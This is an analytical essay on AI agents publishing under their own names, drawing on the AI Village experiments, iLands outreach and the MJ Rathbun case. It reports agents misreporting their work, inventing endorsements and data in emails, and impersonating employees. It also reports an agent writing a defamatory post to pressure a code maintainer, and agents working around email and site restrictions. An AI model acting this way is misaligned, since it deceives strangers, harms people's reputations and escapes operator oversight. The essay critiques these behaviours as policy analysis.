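# Should general-purpose AI agents be allowed to publish under their own name?

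## How an AI agent publishes, and under whose name

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to act on a computer, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in its policy paper *Trustworthy agents in practice* as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" as it works on a task. A general-purpose agent has tools that suit many kinds of goals, usually a web browser, an email account and a command line (a text window for running programs). An agent that can repair software with these tools can also write a blog post about the repair and put it online.

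Some people now let agents publish text without reading it first, and some of the agents sign with a name of their own. The practice has spread well beyond laboratories. On the platform iLands, people set up agents that look for paid work online. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, counted more than 27,000 agents there in September 2026, in a statement that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) reposted. The count includes agents whether or not they send messages, but Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that iLands agents have sent unsolicited messages to journalists, lawyers and academics.

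Such an agent has a developer, an operator and a user. The developer makes the AI model. The operator, a person or an organisation, sets the agent up, gives it accounts and keeps it running. The user is whoever the agent does a task for, and with a personal agent the user and the operator are often the same person. The developer may know little about what the operator does. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent called MJ Rathbun, which offered code to scientific software projects. Its anonymous operator switched it among models from several developers, so that no single company saw everything it did. A maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib wrote the article after the agent attacked them in a blog post.

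### From a goal to a public page

The AI agent MJ Rathbun is a useful example of how an agent goes from being given a goal to publishing, because its operator later described the set-up. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model of the operator's choice to chat apps, files and a command line. The operator gave it its own accounts and told it to find and fix bugs, build a website and "blog frequently" about the work.

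A message from a person can start the loop, and so can OpenClaw's timers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of six OpenClaw agents, describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, and scheduled jobs that wake it at set times. MJ Rathbun's operator had the agent create reminders of this kind for almost everything.

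The harness, the ordinary software around the model, then puts together the prompt. It passes text to the model and carries out the model's tool calls, which it can also block or pause. The prompt includes recent messages, the agent's notes from earlier sessions and the instruction file, which describes in plain language who the agent is and what it may do. OpenClaw splits this text into several files, including one for the agent's persona and one for its operating rules, and the agent can edit all of them.

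The model's reply is only text. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles that reply. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, which the harness executes, adding the result to the prompt for the next round. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

To publish a blog post, the model might first output a request to create a file containing the post, and the harness writes the file to disk. In the next round, the model outputs a command to upload the file to a web host under the agent's account, and the harness runs it. The host checks only the account's login, which doesn't show whether a person has read the post, and then serves the page to anyone who visits. The harness adds a confirmation to the prompt, and the model goes on to its next task.

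Agents can also work through the screen. The AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which AI agents pursue goals together. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the server takes a screenshot, the model outputs a place to click or text to type, and the server carries out the action. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents used the normal Gmail page this way to send programmers unsolicited thank-you notes.

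The harness can stop a post after the model requests it and before it goes out. Anthropic's apps let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can be free to read a calendar but have to ask before it sends someone an invitation. This works well when sending is a separate action, but often it isn't. MJ Rathbun published its blog posts through the same command-line program that it used to submit code to GitHub, the site where many programmers store and discuss their work. That made the program a broadcast tool, which is any tool that puts an agent's words before people who did not ask for them, such as a blog, a social media account or email to strangers. Blocking the program would have stopped both the code and the blog, so an operator who wanted only the code would have needed a rule about what the program could send and where.

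The instruction to "blog frequently" gave MJ Rathbun standing permission to publish, so nobody had to approve each post. The operator treated comments the same way, and usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported that someone had mentioned it. By the operator's own account, nobody reviewed the post about the matplotlib maintainer before it went online.

People disagree about how much of this is the agent's own initiative. Shapira and colleagues, who ran their agents in early 2026, found little initiative. Humans started most of the actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after their owners had told them to act alone. The agents hardly ever used timers to pursue a goal unprompted, though the timers were buggy during the study, which may explain part of this. iLands looks different seven months later. According to Koebler, Tang told one recipient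 that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. As a founder, Tang has an interest in saying so. But even if that is true and no person picked the recipient, people set up iLands so that its agents have to earn the money that pays for their computing, which made sales letters likely without any directive.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest case, an agent drafts a text and a person publishes it. For example, a shop owner asks an agent for a notice about new opening hours, corrects it and posts it from the shop's account. The agent has served as a writing aid, and the owner has read the text and decided to publish it.

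An agent can also publish in its user's name, so the recipient sees a message from the user even if the agent wrote it. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a user claimed ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. This is one person's allegation, but it is common enough for people to connect an agent to a personal mailbox and let it send email, which allows it to write as them.

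An agent can also publish in its own name, through an account or signature that presents the agent, rather than its operator or user, as the author. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reproduces an unrequested email that the newsletter's writer got from "Leo Ashford". The email corrected a claim on the writer's website's error page about the origin of the number 404. The sender introduced itself as an AI agent that did "verified internet archaeology" and was looking for work. Similar emails from the same platform offered research for around $25. "Leo Ashford" sounds human, but an agent can also use its model's name, as in the AI Village's thank-you notes, which carried signatures such as "Claude Opus 4.5".

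This report is about the last arrangement, in which an agent publishes under its own name, and the other two serve as comparisons. When a person publishes an agent's draft, someone has read it. When an agent writes as its user, the reader at least has a known person to complain to, and that person's reputation suffers if the message is wrong or rude. When an agent posts under its own name, there may be no one who read the post beforehand and no known person to complain to.

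An agent that publishes under its own name may still have a careful editor. *When the Senders Are Machines*, an essay by Kgomo, who received one of the iLands emails, discusses a message that the philosopher Toby Ord received from "Sam Ellis", a self-described AI agent and journalist. According to the message, a human operator reviews the agent's publication decisions. Kgomo had only a screenshot and could not confirm any of this, but he points out that a human who reviews what the agent publishes has not necessarily approved the email to Ord. The name on a message is therefore a poor guide to how much review it had, since even an agent that writes as its user may have no editor.

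### Why removing the email tool does not settle the matter

After complaints about the Christmas emails, the AI Village team changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited email. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) first thought this a poor solution, since the team could have disabled the agents' email accounts. He then realised that the agents would need the instruction anyway, because they had free use of a computer and could open a browser and get around the restriction by "registering for a free webmail account elsewhere". On this view, an agent with general access to a computer can publish even if its operator takes away its email account or blog.

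How easily agents manage this in practice is less clear. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University, home to several of the researchers behind *Agents of Chaos*, has given two rather different accounts of its own agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the lab's web page introducing them, says that when the agents needed email, they installed and configured Hydroxide, a program that connects other mail software to ProtonMail, and began to send messages. "Nobody told them how," the page says. One agent, Mira, emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop.

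The paper gives a more cautious account than the web page. Setting up email "required significant human assistance", Shapira and colleagues write, and their appendix describes the attempt with an agent called Ash. Ash could not register for an account through the browser, so the researchers helped it sign up with ProtonMail. Logging in then failed because the browser tool did not work with ProtonMail's site. A second AI assistant helped the researchers find command-line mail programs and work through their problems, and an email from Ash arrived the next day. The paper also mentions an agent that worked out a complete mail set-up alone over hours of trial and error, but calls such reliable self-configuration the exception. Because the paper reports failures as well as successes, it deserves more weight than the web page. In early 2026, an agent free to act on its own could sometimes set up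 its own email but usually needed help.

A later case suggests that agents have got further. On 2 September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails he had received (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, 2026). The first came from a sender that described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude and signed as "Tenner". It said it had full control of a rented server, a digital wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It also said its rules barred it from using its operator's identity or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. It reported that it had set up its own mail server and that receiving systems had accepted six of its seven messages.

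The agent had less success elsewhere. Captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, had blocked it from the newsletter service Substack and several social networks. GitHub had refused its connection because it came from a data centre, and one forum had deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old. No identity check had stopped it in twenty hours, because the other obstacles came first. All of this is the agent's own account, which Schneier did not vouch for. The other email he published came from another self-described autonomous agent, which had used an outside provider because most mail services would not accept messages from its own server.

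Tenner's email also contains a policy argument. The agent said in the first line of every post that it was an AI, but the websites' defences treated it like a program that had disclosed nothing. If that is typical, sites that block all agents give operators no reason to label their agents and some reason to disguise them.

Such obstacles matter less once companies sell a way around them. *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes MachineMail, a service launched in early November 2026 that offers agents real inboxes. Agents can use these to sign up for other services and receive confirmation codes.

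Removing the tool still helps, because it closes the easiest route and because an operator who later finds an unknown mail account knows that something has gone wrong. But an operator who wants to rule publishing out also has to restrict which websites the computer can reach, which programs it can run, and which passwords it holds. Even then, gaps can remain. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex, which limits access to files and the network, applies only to the command-line tool that comes with the product, and that tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

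### What sets publishing apart

Most of what agents do reaches only the people who asked for it. A programming agent mainly produces code on the user's own machine, which the user can inspect and, with a saved copy, restore. A post or an email goes to other people, who have not consented to it, and writing it well does not change that. Kgomo distinguishes whether a message is relevant, whether the recipient invited it and whether the sender respects a refusal. A well-researched sales letter may pass only the first test. The operator also cannot remove an email from a stranger's inbox. Irreversible actions like this make up a small share of agents' work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, with an email to a customer as the example. Claude did the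 classifying, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the figure is a poor guide to agents whose whole job is to contact people.

A progress note on an agent's own website reaches people who chose to visit, while a cold email reaches someone who didn't ask for it. The AI Village already makes a similar distinction. Its agents need the team's approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for humans, but they may reply freely to anyone who wrote to them first. A single yes or no for all publishing would ignore such distinctions, so a usable rule has to state which posts an agent may publish under its own name, to whom, after what review, and who is responsible for them.

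## What agents have achieved with public channels, and what it cost strangers

Much of the evidence on what agents do with public channels comes from the AI Village, where agents have worked on open-ended goals in public view every weekday since April 2025. The organisers give each agent a Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat, then set a goal such as raising money for charity or building an audience on Substack. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 19 models and 16 goals between April and December 2025. She helps run the Village and has an interest in its success, but she describes its failures at length.

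Money and audiences are the easiest benefits to count. People also hope that publishing will give operators a readable log of the agent's work, help researchers learn how agents behave outside the laboratory, replace hidden ghostwriting with openly labeled AI writing, and perhaps let the models express their own views.

### Fundraising and events

The Village's first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Four agents worked on this for about two hours a day over 30 days, and members of the public could join their chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most, setting up a donation page, opening a Twitter account, sending a press release and holding a public Q&A. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. In a final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents reported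 17 supporters for the first charity and 9 for the second, and put the total at 28.3% of their $7,000 target. Another agent, o1, was supposed to handle Reddit, but the site suspended it for being a bot before it had earned enough standing to post.

For their second goal, the agents wrote an interactive story and tried to gather 100 people to celebrate it. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, according to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, the Sage initiative behind the Village. The agent o3 had started the venue search with a budget it had made up, and it later invented a list of 93 contacts. The agents spent four days looking for the list even though several people told them it had never existed. Humans gave a good deal of help. The organisers eventually asked the agents to drop the venue search and pick a park, and arranged for someone to stream the event.

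The host, Schiavo, volunteered after seeing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's request on Twitter. She writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that the agent answered her offer within 15 minutes, and that she took part mostly out of curiosity. Most of the audience were people she knew, though one said they had flown in from Texas. She enjoyed the evening, despite a QR code that didn't work and a plot that broke at the first vote. Because she had written to the agents first, all their emails to her were welcome.

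Later in 2025 the agents sold about $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and started several Substack newsletters, the most popular of which gained 98 subscribers in a week. Tekofsky adds that Village viewers were often the audience and the customers.

In 2026 the agents held another fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders. The models were much more capable by then and produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. They raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop in money raised mainly to a smaller human following. Humans could no longer join the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On a small blogging platform for agents, one Claude Opus agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

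An event in June 2026 went much the same way. Fifteen of the more than 70 people who had signed up came to a rented hall in San Francisco, according to a summary in AI Digest (2026) that was written by a Claude model and may contain errors. Schiavo, this time assigned to assist the agents, signed the rental agreement and did the shopping.

The achievements are real but small, and they depended on people already interested in AI agents. Binksmith reports that running the Village cost around $10,000 a month by June 2026, so it would make no sense as a way to raise money. The second fundraiser also suggests that better writing and websites don't help much when few people are looking. An operator who wants more from an agent's public channels will therefore be tempted to have it contact people who aren't looking, and most of the problems described below come from such contact.

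### Logs and research

An operator who tells an agent to blog about its work, as MJ Rathbun's did, gets a readable running account that others can check. These accounts need checking, because agents in the Village have misreported their work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent emails for its online store and set up Instagram and Google pages, but a fan wrote in to point out that it had done none of this. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

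During the 2026 fundraiser, gemini-3-1-pro published *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed* on a programmers' blogging site, announcing that the agents had raised $235 and beaten the previous year's total. That total was actually $1,984. The agents had seen $232 on one agent's page and mistaken it for the whole amount. After one of the organisers corrected them, gemini-3-1-pro published an update titled *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*. An outside supporter also noticed that links under the videos were cut off, and complained that the campaign's thank-you generator felt "kinda like your lying" because the agents did not write the thanks. According to AI Digest, the agents fixed such problems quickly.

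Public posts can thus bring in corrections if someone reads them. But an operator who wants to know what an agent did is better off with the transcript the harness records. The Village publishes these transcripts, and Willison used them to reconstruct minute by minute how an agent came to send one email, including its failed attempts. A blog post by the agent would probably have mentioned only that it sent the email. A transcript also doesn't require an account in the agent's name, and nobody has to read it.

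The transcripts are also the Village's main research product. Tekofsky argues that ordinary benchmarks show whether a model can solve a coding problem, but not what it does with a computer, internet access and a vague goal. The team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to make something up and then did so. It has since opened more than a year of data to outside researchers. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, a supporter who gave $100,000 guessed that AI safety funders should be spending $4 million a year on the project.

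Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs", meaning that they show a behaviour can happen but not how often it does. The Village runs one copy of each model, and that copy keeps its memory from goal to goal, so an odd habit may come from the model or from something the copy once wrote in its notes. The agents also influence each other. The results are still useful, especially for learning about long tasks that laboratories rarely test. It is harder to say how much of this knowledge requires agents to contact strangers, but the emails below give a partial answer.

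### Text that a machine signs

People already publish a lot of AI-written text as their own. If agents are allowed to sign their work, readers at least know that an AI wrote it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has accounts labelled "(bot)", and Village agents used two of them in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began by introducing itself as one of a group of AI agents "run by AI Digest" and linked to the organisers' website. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) posted two updates on the fundraising campaign in an open thread, the first when it had raised $65 and the second at $115, and linked to a page where readers could check the totals.

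Anyone who came across these posts could see that a machine had written them, which project was responsible and where the money would go. Readers voted them down, and four months later the two updates had scores of minus 8 and minus 4. This seems normal for me-too posts on a forum, and the posts were little trouble for readers, who could vote a comment down and scroll on.

Smithsonian magazine reports that AI systems prepared and reviewed all the work at Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, and that an AI had to have done enough on each paper to count as something like its lead author. The organisers put the submissions online with the AI and human reviews. Where a conference forbids AI authors, a researcher who relied heavily on one has a reason to hide it. Agents4Science removed that reason, and everyone who attended or read the papers knew that the work came from AI systems.

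A label works well in such places because readers have come by choice and can leave. It helps less when the text arrives in someone's inbox, as the Village's Christmas emails later showed. Agents may also write things without a label. An agent that ran a café in Stockholm impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

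### A newsletter for a retired model

One unusual reason to let an AI publish is that it may want to. Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, after a structured interview about the model's view of its own retirement. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside answering people's questions. Staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The result was *Claude's Corner*, a newsletter planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months.

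Anthropic's staff said they would review each of Claude Opus 3's essays and post it to the newsletter by hand, so the model did not run the newsletter as an agent. They said they would not edit the essays and would set "a high bar for vetoing any content". Anthropic also said that the model does not speak for the company, which does not necessarily endorse what the model writes.

Anthropic is uncertain whether its models have any moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake, but it thinks acting on their stated preferences is worthwhile when doing so takes little effort. A newsletter takes little effort, and its readers have chosen to read it. The argument's weak point is the evidence for the preference. Anthropic says that a model's answers in these interviews can depend on the context and on how far the model trusts the company. The interviewers also suggested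 the blog, so the model's enthusiasm may only reflect a tendency to agree. Even taken at face value, the preference doesn't support unreviewed publishing, because the model asked for a way to share its thoughts and got one with a reviewer in place.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

In October 2025 the Village's goal was to reduce global poverty. The agents built a web tool that tells people which benefits they may be entitled to, and planned to promote it on Reddit. Reddit blocked them, so on 28 October they switched to email. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), another AI-written summary, reports that they had contacted more than 50 organisations by the end of that day. In November the agents built a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it.

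Four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two projects over about two weeks. Tekofsky reviewed the emails in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* and found that most contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

One of the false statements can be traced to a refusal from the development charity Heifer International. Two of its representatives replied separately to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. Opus 4.1 read its reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had declined but had "engaged with our outreach", and took this as evidence that the charity had reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of a product.

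The agents wrote the claim into their notes, which they reread in every later session. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and the supposed validation, and it doesn't seem to have noticed the conflict. The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, although o3 had done that test, and at one point it named a senior director as the tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more organisations would soon join. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added that Heifer saw potential for addiction recovery programmes. Even Opus 4.1, which had read its own refusal correctly, eventually described the tool as "validated and deploying globally".

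*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village (Kozobarich), includes the most inflated version, which appeared in an email. According to the email, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%. Meanwhile, the agents had not received any other real answer, and they sent follow-ups that cited Heifer and warned of a "TODAY ONLY" deadline.

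Tekofsky found no stated intent to lie in the agents' reasoning or notes. Kozobarich points to the agents' memory. When an agent shortens its notes, it keeps the conclusion but tends to drop the doubts about it, and in the next session it treats the conclusion as settled. When there are several agents, one can also repeat another's claim as fact.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the emails about the puzzle game came to include false claims without any misread reply. Most were accurate at first, and the false claims appeared after five or ten messages. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had adopted the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented user numbers and testimonials from teachers. GPT-5 made similar claims in only seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful ones. With so few emails from each, this is weak evidence about the models, but it suggests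 that an agent's claims need checking against a source when its task is repeated persuasion.

Heifer had only answered its mail, but letters to other charities then presented it as an endorser. Any of those charities that took the claim seriously would have had to write to Heifer to learn it was false.

### The Christmas emails

On 22 December 2025 the organisers gave the agents a new goal, which was to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents soon settled on thank-you emails to programmers and teachers, and kept careful records of how many they had sent. They sent hundreds, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), again in an AI-written summary. By Christmas Day they had received one clearly positive reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs.

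Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, got his email that day. The transcripts that Willison extracted show that Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made to Go's code on GitHub, which brings up a page that includes the author's email. Over four short sessions, the agent entered the address, the subject and six paragraphs of praise for his work. It then clicked "Send". The organisers had asked for confirmation that the recipient appreciated the gesture, but the agent checked only that the number of emails in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. It then declared the act complete and began to look for the next recipient, six minutes after it had reported finding Pike's address.

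The email was signed Claude Opus 4.5, linked to the Village and included a warning that the project publishes all conversations with its agents. Pike responded in a public post that he couldn't remember the last time he had been this angry. Much of his anger was about the AI industry's use of money and resources, and being thanked by one of its products for his work on simpler software made it worse. Willison also saw comments from people who took the signature to mean that Anthropic had emailed Pike and were outraged at the company, which had no part in running the experiment.

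Others complained to the agents directly. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, wrote only "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov asked Claude Opus 4.5 to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and to confirm that it had.

Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied to Willison's article on Twitter. He explained that the team gave the agents email accounts to see how well they could do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. The agents had not emailed many people until recently, he said, so the team had not thought much about the problem. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but admitted that people had reacted more negatively than the team expected, and that it should probably have told the agents to stop during the poverty goal. Besides banning unsolicited email, the team soon barred the agents from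 commenting or contributing code on GitHub.

Tekofsky had published her findings about the 300 emails on 21 November, a month before the new goal began. The team already knew that its agents sent strangers false claims in bulk, and had written about it well, but still gave them a goal that rewarded contacting as many people as possible. Such findings don't help the next recipients unless the team changes the experiment.

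### The café

Agents can also use up other people's time without sending unwanted email. In 2026, the start-up Andon Labs put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge of a Stockholm café with human baristas (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human*, Associated Press). The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

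*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account that when the agent noticed such mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. The agent also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Willison thought this "a whole lot worse" than the email to Pike.

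I would agree, at least about the emails to suppliers, because a supplier can delete a thank-you note but has to act on a cancelled order.

### Who pays for a message

Writing to a stranger takes time, which discourages people from sending letters that are unlikely to be worth it. Using an agent removes most of that restraint. The Village's $10,000 a month, spread over 15 agents that each run for 20 hours a week, comes to just under $8 per agent an hour. On Christmas morning Claude Opus 4.5 sent an email about every 15 minutes, including research time, so each email cost about $2. That is high because the agent had to look at a screenshot after every click in Gmail. An agent that sends mail through the command line can skip the screenshots, which may well reduce the cost to a few cents per email.

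Making messages easier to send doesn't reduce the time recipients spend on them. A thank-you note takes perhaps a minute to open, understand and delete. A claim such as Heifer's supposed endorsement takes longer, because the better a letter is written, the harder it is to tell from its style whether it is true. If 30 charity workers had each spent ten minutes on one of those emails, they would have lost five hours of work in total to a campaign that produced nothing.

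Binksmith was probably right that the Christmas emails took little of anyone's time, but the time adds up when many operators reason like this. If each of the 27,000 agents on iLands sent one email a day, and each email took a minute to deal with, the recipients would together spend 450 hours a day on them. Each operator would see only a tiny part of this. The sender also gains even if only one recipient in a hundred answers and the rest have lost time.

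People send bulk email too, which is why spam filters exist, but it is usually easy to recognise because everyone gets the same text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about Pike's own books and programs, as a sincere admirer would. If agents send many such letters, recipients will have to be more suspicious of all admiring letters, including those from people.

### Who should decide to contact a stranger

Willison accepts that the Village is an interesting test of what AI models can do, but he objects to its use of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought Tekofsky's article about the 300 emails missed the point by focusing on false claims, since everyone knows that agents make mistakes. He was bothered that the organisers let agents write to real people without human review. He argues that choosing to take up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". After the café, he argued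 more broadly that operators should stay involved in any outgoing action that affects other people.

The organisers answer that some things only show up in the real world. Tekofsky argues that agents that can use computers as well as people do will matter a great deal, so it is worth knowing early how they behave when nobody guides them. The false endorsements and the Christmas emails are examples, since nobody prompted the agents to do either. People may also learn about the risks of stronger agents from the public mistakes of weak ones, with fairly little harm done.

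I find this a persuasive case for open-ended experiments, but a less persuasive one for delivering the emails. Most of the 300 went to addresses that did not exist, and Tekofsky could study the false claims in those just as well as in the rest. The team could have held back every email and learned almost as much about how agents exaggerate. It would have lost the replies, including the refusal from Heifer that agents turned into an endorsement, but researchers could write a refusal themselves or ask volunteers to play the charities.

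Willison's rule also has a weakness, because people misjudge strangers too. The organisers had not expected the Christmas emails to cause such anger, so if one of them had read the email to Pike beforehand, they might have approved it. Review would have helped mainly by making each email take some of the sender's time. Someone who had to read hundreds of thank-you notes would have seen that this was a mass mailing, and would probably have stopped long before the end. The Village introduced its approval rule after seeing that agents often overestimated what their messages were worth to recipients.

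### If a person presses "publish"

Most of the benefits remain if an agent only drafts and a person publishes. *Claude's Corner* already works this way. A labelled post on the EA Forum discloses its author just as clearly if someone reads it first, and it can name that person too. The donation pages, the park event and the newsletters needed a handful of public announcements, which one of the organisers could have approved in a few minutes a day. An operator who wants a record of the agent's work can read the transcript or a private log and publish the parts that others might find useful.

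Research loses more, because checking messages changes the result of any study of what agents do when nobody checks them. An agent that knows about the review may also write more carefully. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by having the harness hold an email while the agent believes it was sent, but they then have to deceive the agent and invent the replies. Some questions, such as how the public reacts to an agent over several months, do require real contact, but it can be limited to people who agreed to it, as the 23 people in Dolores Park show.

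Requiring a person's approval also slows an agent down. AI Digest's summary of the 2026 fundraiser lists slow approvals among the obstacles. A day's delay in a first email to a stranger rarely matters to anyone but the sender, but it matters more in a conversation that someone else has started. The day before the park event, Schiavo offered to host it, and a quick answer was useful to her. Replies like this are the best case for letting an agent write unreviewed, because the other person has asked for a reply and can stop writing back. But the exception should not cover everyone the operator deals with. The café's suppliers had an ongoing relationship with the café, and they still got the "EMERGENCY" emails.

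## How a published post puts pressure on a person

The AI Village's Christmas emails took each recipient a minute or so to read and delete. A public post about a person can do that person far more harm, and they can't delete it because it is on the agent's website. If the person controls something the agent needs, the post also gives them a reason to give it to the agent.

An agent can gain reputational leverage over someone who can block its goal, such as an editor, moderator or code reviewer, by publishing an accusation against them. It searches the web for facts about the person and turns them into the accusation, often by alleging a bad motive. The post names the person, so an employer or anyone else who searches for the name may find it. The person must then spend time replying, leave the accusation unanswered or give way.

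An agent can gain reputational leverage over a person by publishing public facts about them and a guess about their motives. Unlike a blackmailer, it doesn't need a secret, and it can publish first and leave its demand implied. People have long done this to one another in reviews and angry blog posts, but it takes them effort and puts their own reputations at risk. An agent works much faster and may have no reputation to lose.

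The best-documented case is that of MJ Rathbun, the programming agent whose operator had told it to "blog frequently".

### The rejected code

On 10 February 2026 the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a plotting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the opening of the request. The agent wanted to replace one command for combining columns of numbers with a faster one, in places where it had judged the swap safe. It cited measurements in which the new command took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63 in one test, and 27.67 instead of 36.47 in another.

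The measurements came from Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. He had found the possible speed-up, tested it and written it up, which he says took longer than making the change would have. He deliberately left the change as a "good first issue", a small task for beginners learning to contribute. matplotlib also required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for every new contribution. Shambaugh saw that an agent had submitted this one and closed the request, a decision he calls routine on his blog, The Shamblog.

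The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code no matter who wrote it. Nobody had told the agent this when Shambaugh closed the request.

### The post

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked through Shambaugh's contributions to matplotlib and found that he often submitted speed improvements himself. It called him "obsessed with performance" and presented this as hypocrisy. It wrote that he had felt threatened by a program that could do his work and had "tried to protect his little fiefdom", and it called the refusal discrimination. It also searched the web for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this", and stated some invented details as fact.

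The accusation was partly true. Shambaugh had closed the request because an agent had written it, and he had not named any fault in the code. But he had kept the task for human beginners, which made his decision look much more reasonable, and readers of the agent's version alone would not have known this.

The agent then linked to the post in the code discussion, where the other maintainers would see it. It wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" and "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" in a comment there, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reproduces.

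The harness also published "Two Hours of War", a post in which the agent listed what it had learned. "Research is weaponizable," it wrote, explaining that a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy and that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior". This is a fair description of reputational leverage. A model's account of its own actions is poor evidence of what caused them, but the list shows that the model could describe the tactic.

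### Fifty-nine hours and six days

A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub, and he published the result on The Shamblog. The agent, MJ Rathbun, had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

According to Unreplug's *Judge the Code*, the agent apologized the day after the attack in a post titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", where it wrote that it had "crossed a line". Unreplug also reports that the attack post then disappeared from the blog. Shambaugh writes that it stayed up, and takes this as a sign that no person was looking after the blog. He followed the case more closely, so his version is more likely to be right.

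When the agent told its operator that people had reacted badly, the operator, by their own account, replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why. They then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The agent stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

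### What happened to Shambaugh's reputation

Shambaugh reports on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who had read his article or the full code discussion tended to side with him. This is his impression, not a survey, and he was the post's target. His account is still plausible, because the post made a simple complaint about fairness, and a reader would have had to open a long technical discussion to find out what was wrong with it.

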